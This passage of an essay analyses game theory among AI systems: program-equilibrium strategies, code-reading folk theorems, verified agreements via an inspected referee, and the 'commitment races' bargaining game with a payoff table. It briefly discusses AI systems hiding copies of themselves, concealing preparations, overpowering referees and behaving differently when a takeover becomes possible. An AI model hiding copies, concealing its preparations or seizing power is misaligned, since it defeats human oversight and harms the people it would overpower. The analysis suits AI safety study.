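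The other design cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that action. Two such programs simulate each other through about 100 levels on average until one of them cooperates by chance, and each level above then copies that cooperation. With g = 1, a player who submits a program that always defects averages 0.02 instead of 1.

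A folk theorem also holds for programs that can read each other's code. They can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax payoffs in a single round, so they don't need to be patient. These payoffs include very unequal bargains as well as fair ones.

Reading code works because each program, like those in Axelrod's tournaments, is committed to doing what its code says. A powerful AI system would have to prove that the code it shows is the code that will run, and that it has no hidden copy. Today's models consist largely of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, so even a complete copy of a model may not reveal what it would do when a takeover became possible. People also can't offer source code in return.

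Verified agreements face some of the same problems. Two systems might let a third system, which both have inspected, hold and divide a disputed resource. Or they might accept continuous inspections, which help if they reveal a breach before the violator has gained much. Neither method requires the systems to trust each other's records, but both fail if either system can overpower the referee or hide its preparations.

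### The race to commit first

Being able to commit can also make a single encounter more dangerous. Suppose two systems have to divide 100 units, and each can either stay flexible or bind itself to accept no less than 80. Two flexible systems split the units equally, and a flexible system that meets a committed one takes the remaining 20. If both commit, they fight and destroy all 100 units.

| | Other stays flexible | Other commits |
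|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **Commit** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

If one system sees that the other has already committed, its best reply is to accept 20, so each wants to commit first. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. The winner may be the system that thinks least before it binds itself, because a system that takes time to learn about the other gives the other time to commit.

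If they choose at the same moment, neither can adjust to the other. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits with probability 0.6. They destroy the resource 36 per cent of the time and average 32 each, although each would get 50 if both stayed flexible.

A system could try to discourage such demands by committing to refuse any share below half. The other side then has no reason to demand 80 if it learns of this before making its own commitment, but if it has already committed to demanding 80, the two fight. They may also disagree about what an equal share is, especially if one contributed more or values the resource differently, and then they can fight even though each considers its own commitment fair. Two systems that divide a resource only once also lack the reason for moderation that patient players had in Pei's model, where each division affected later ones.
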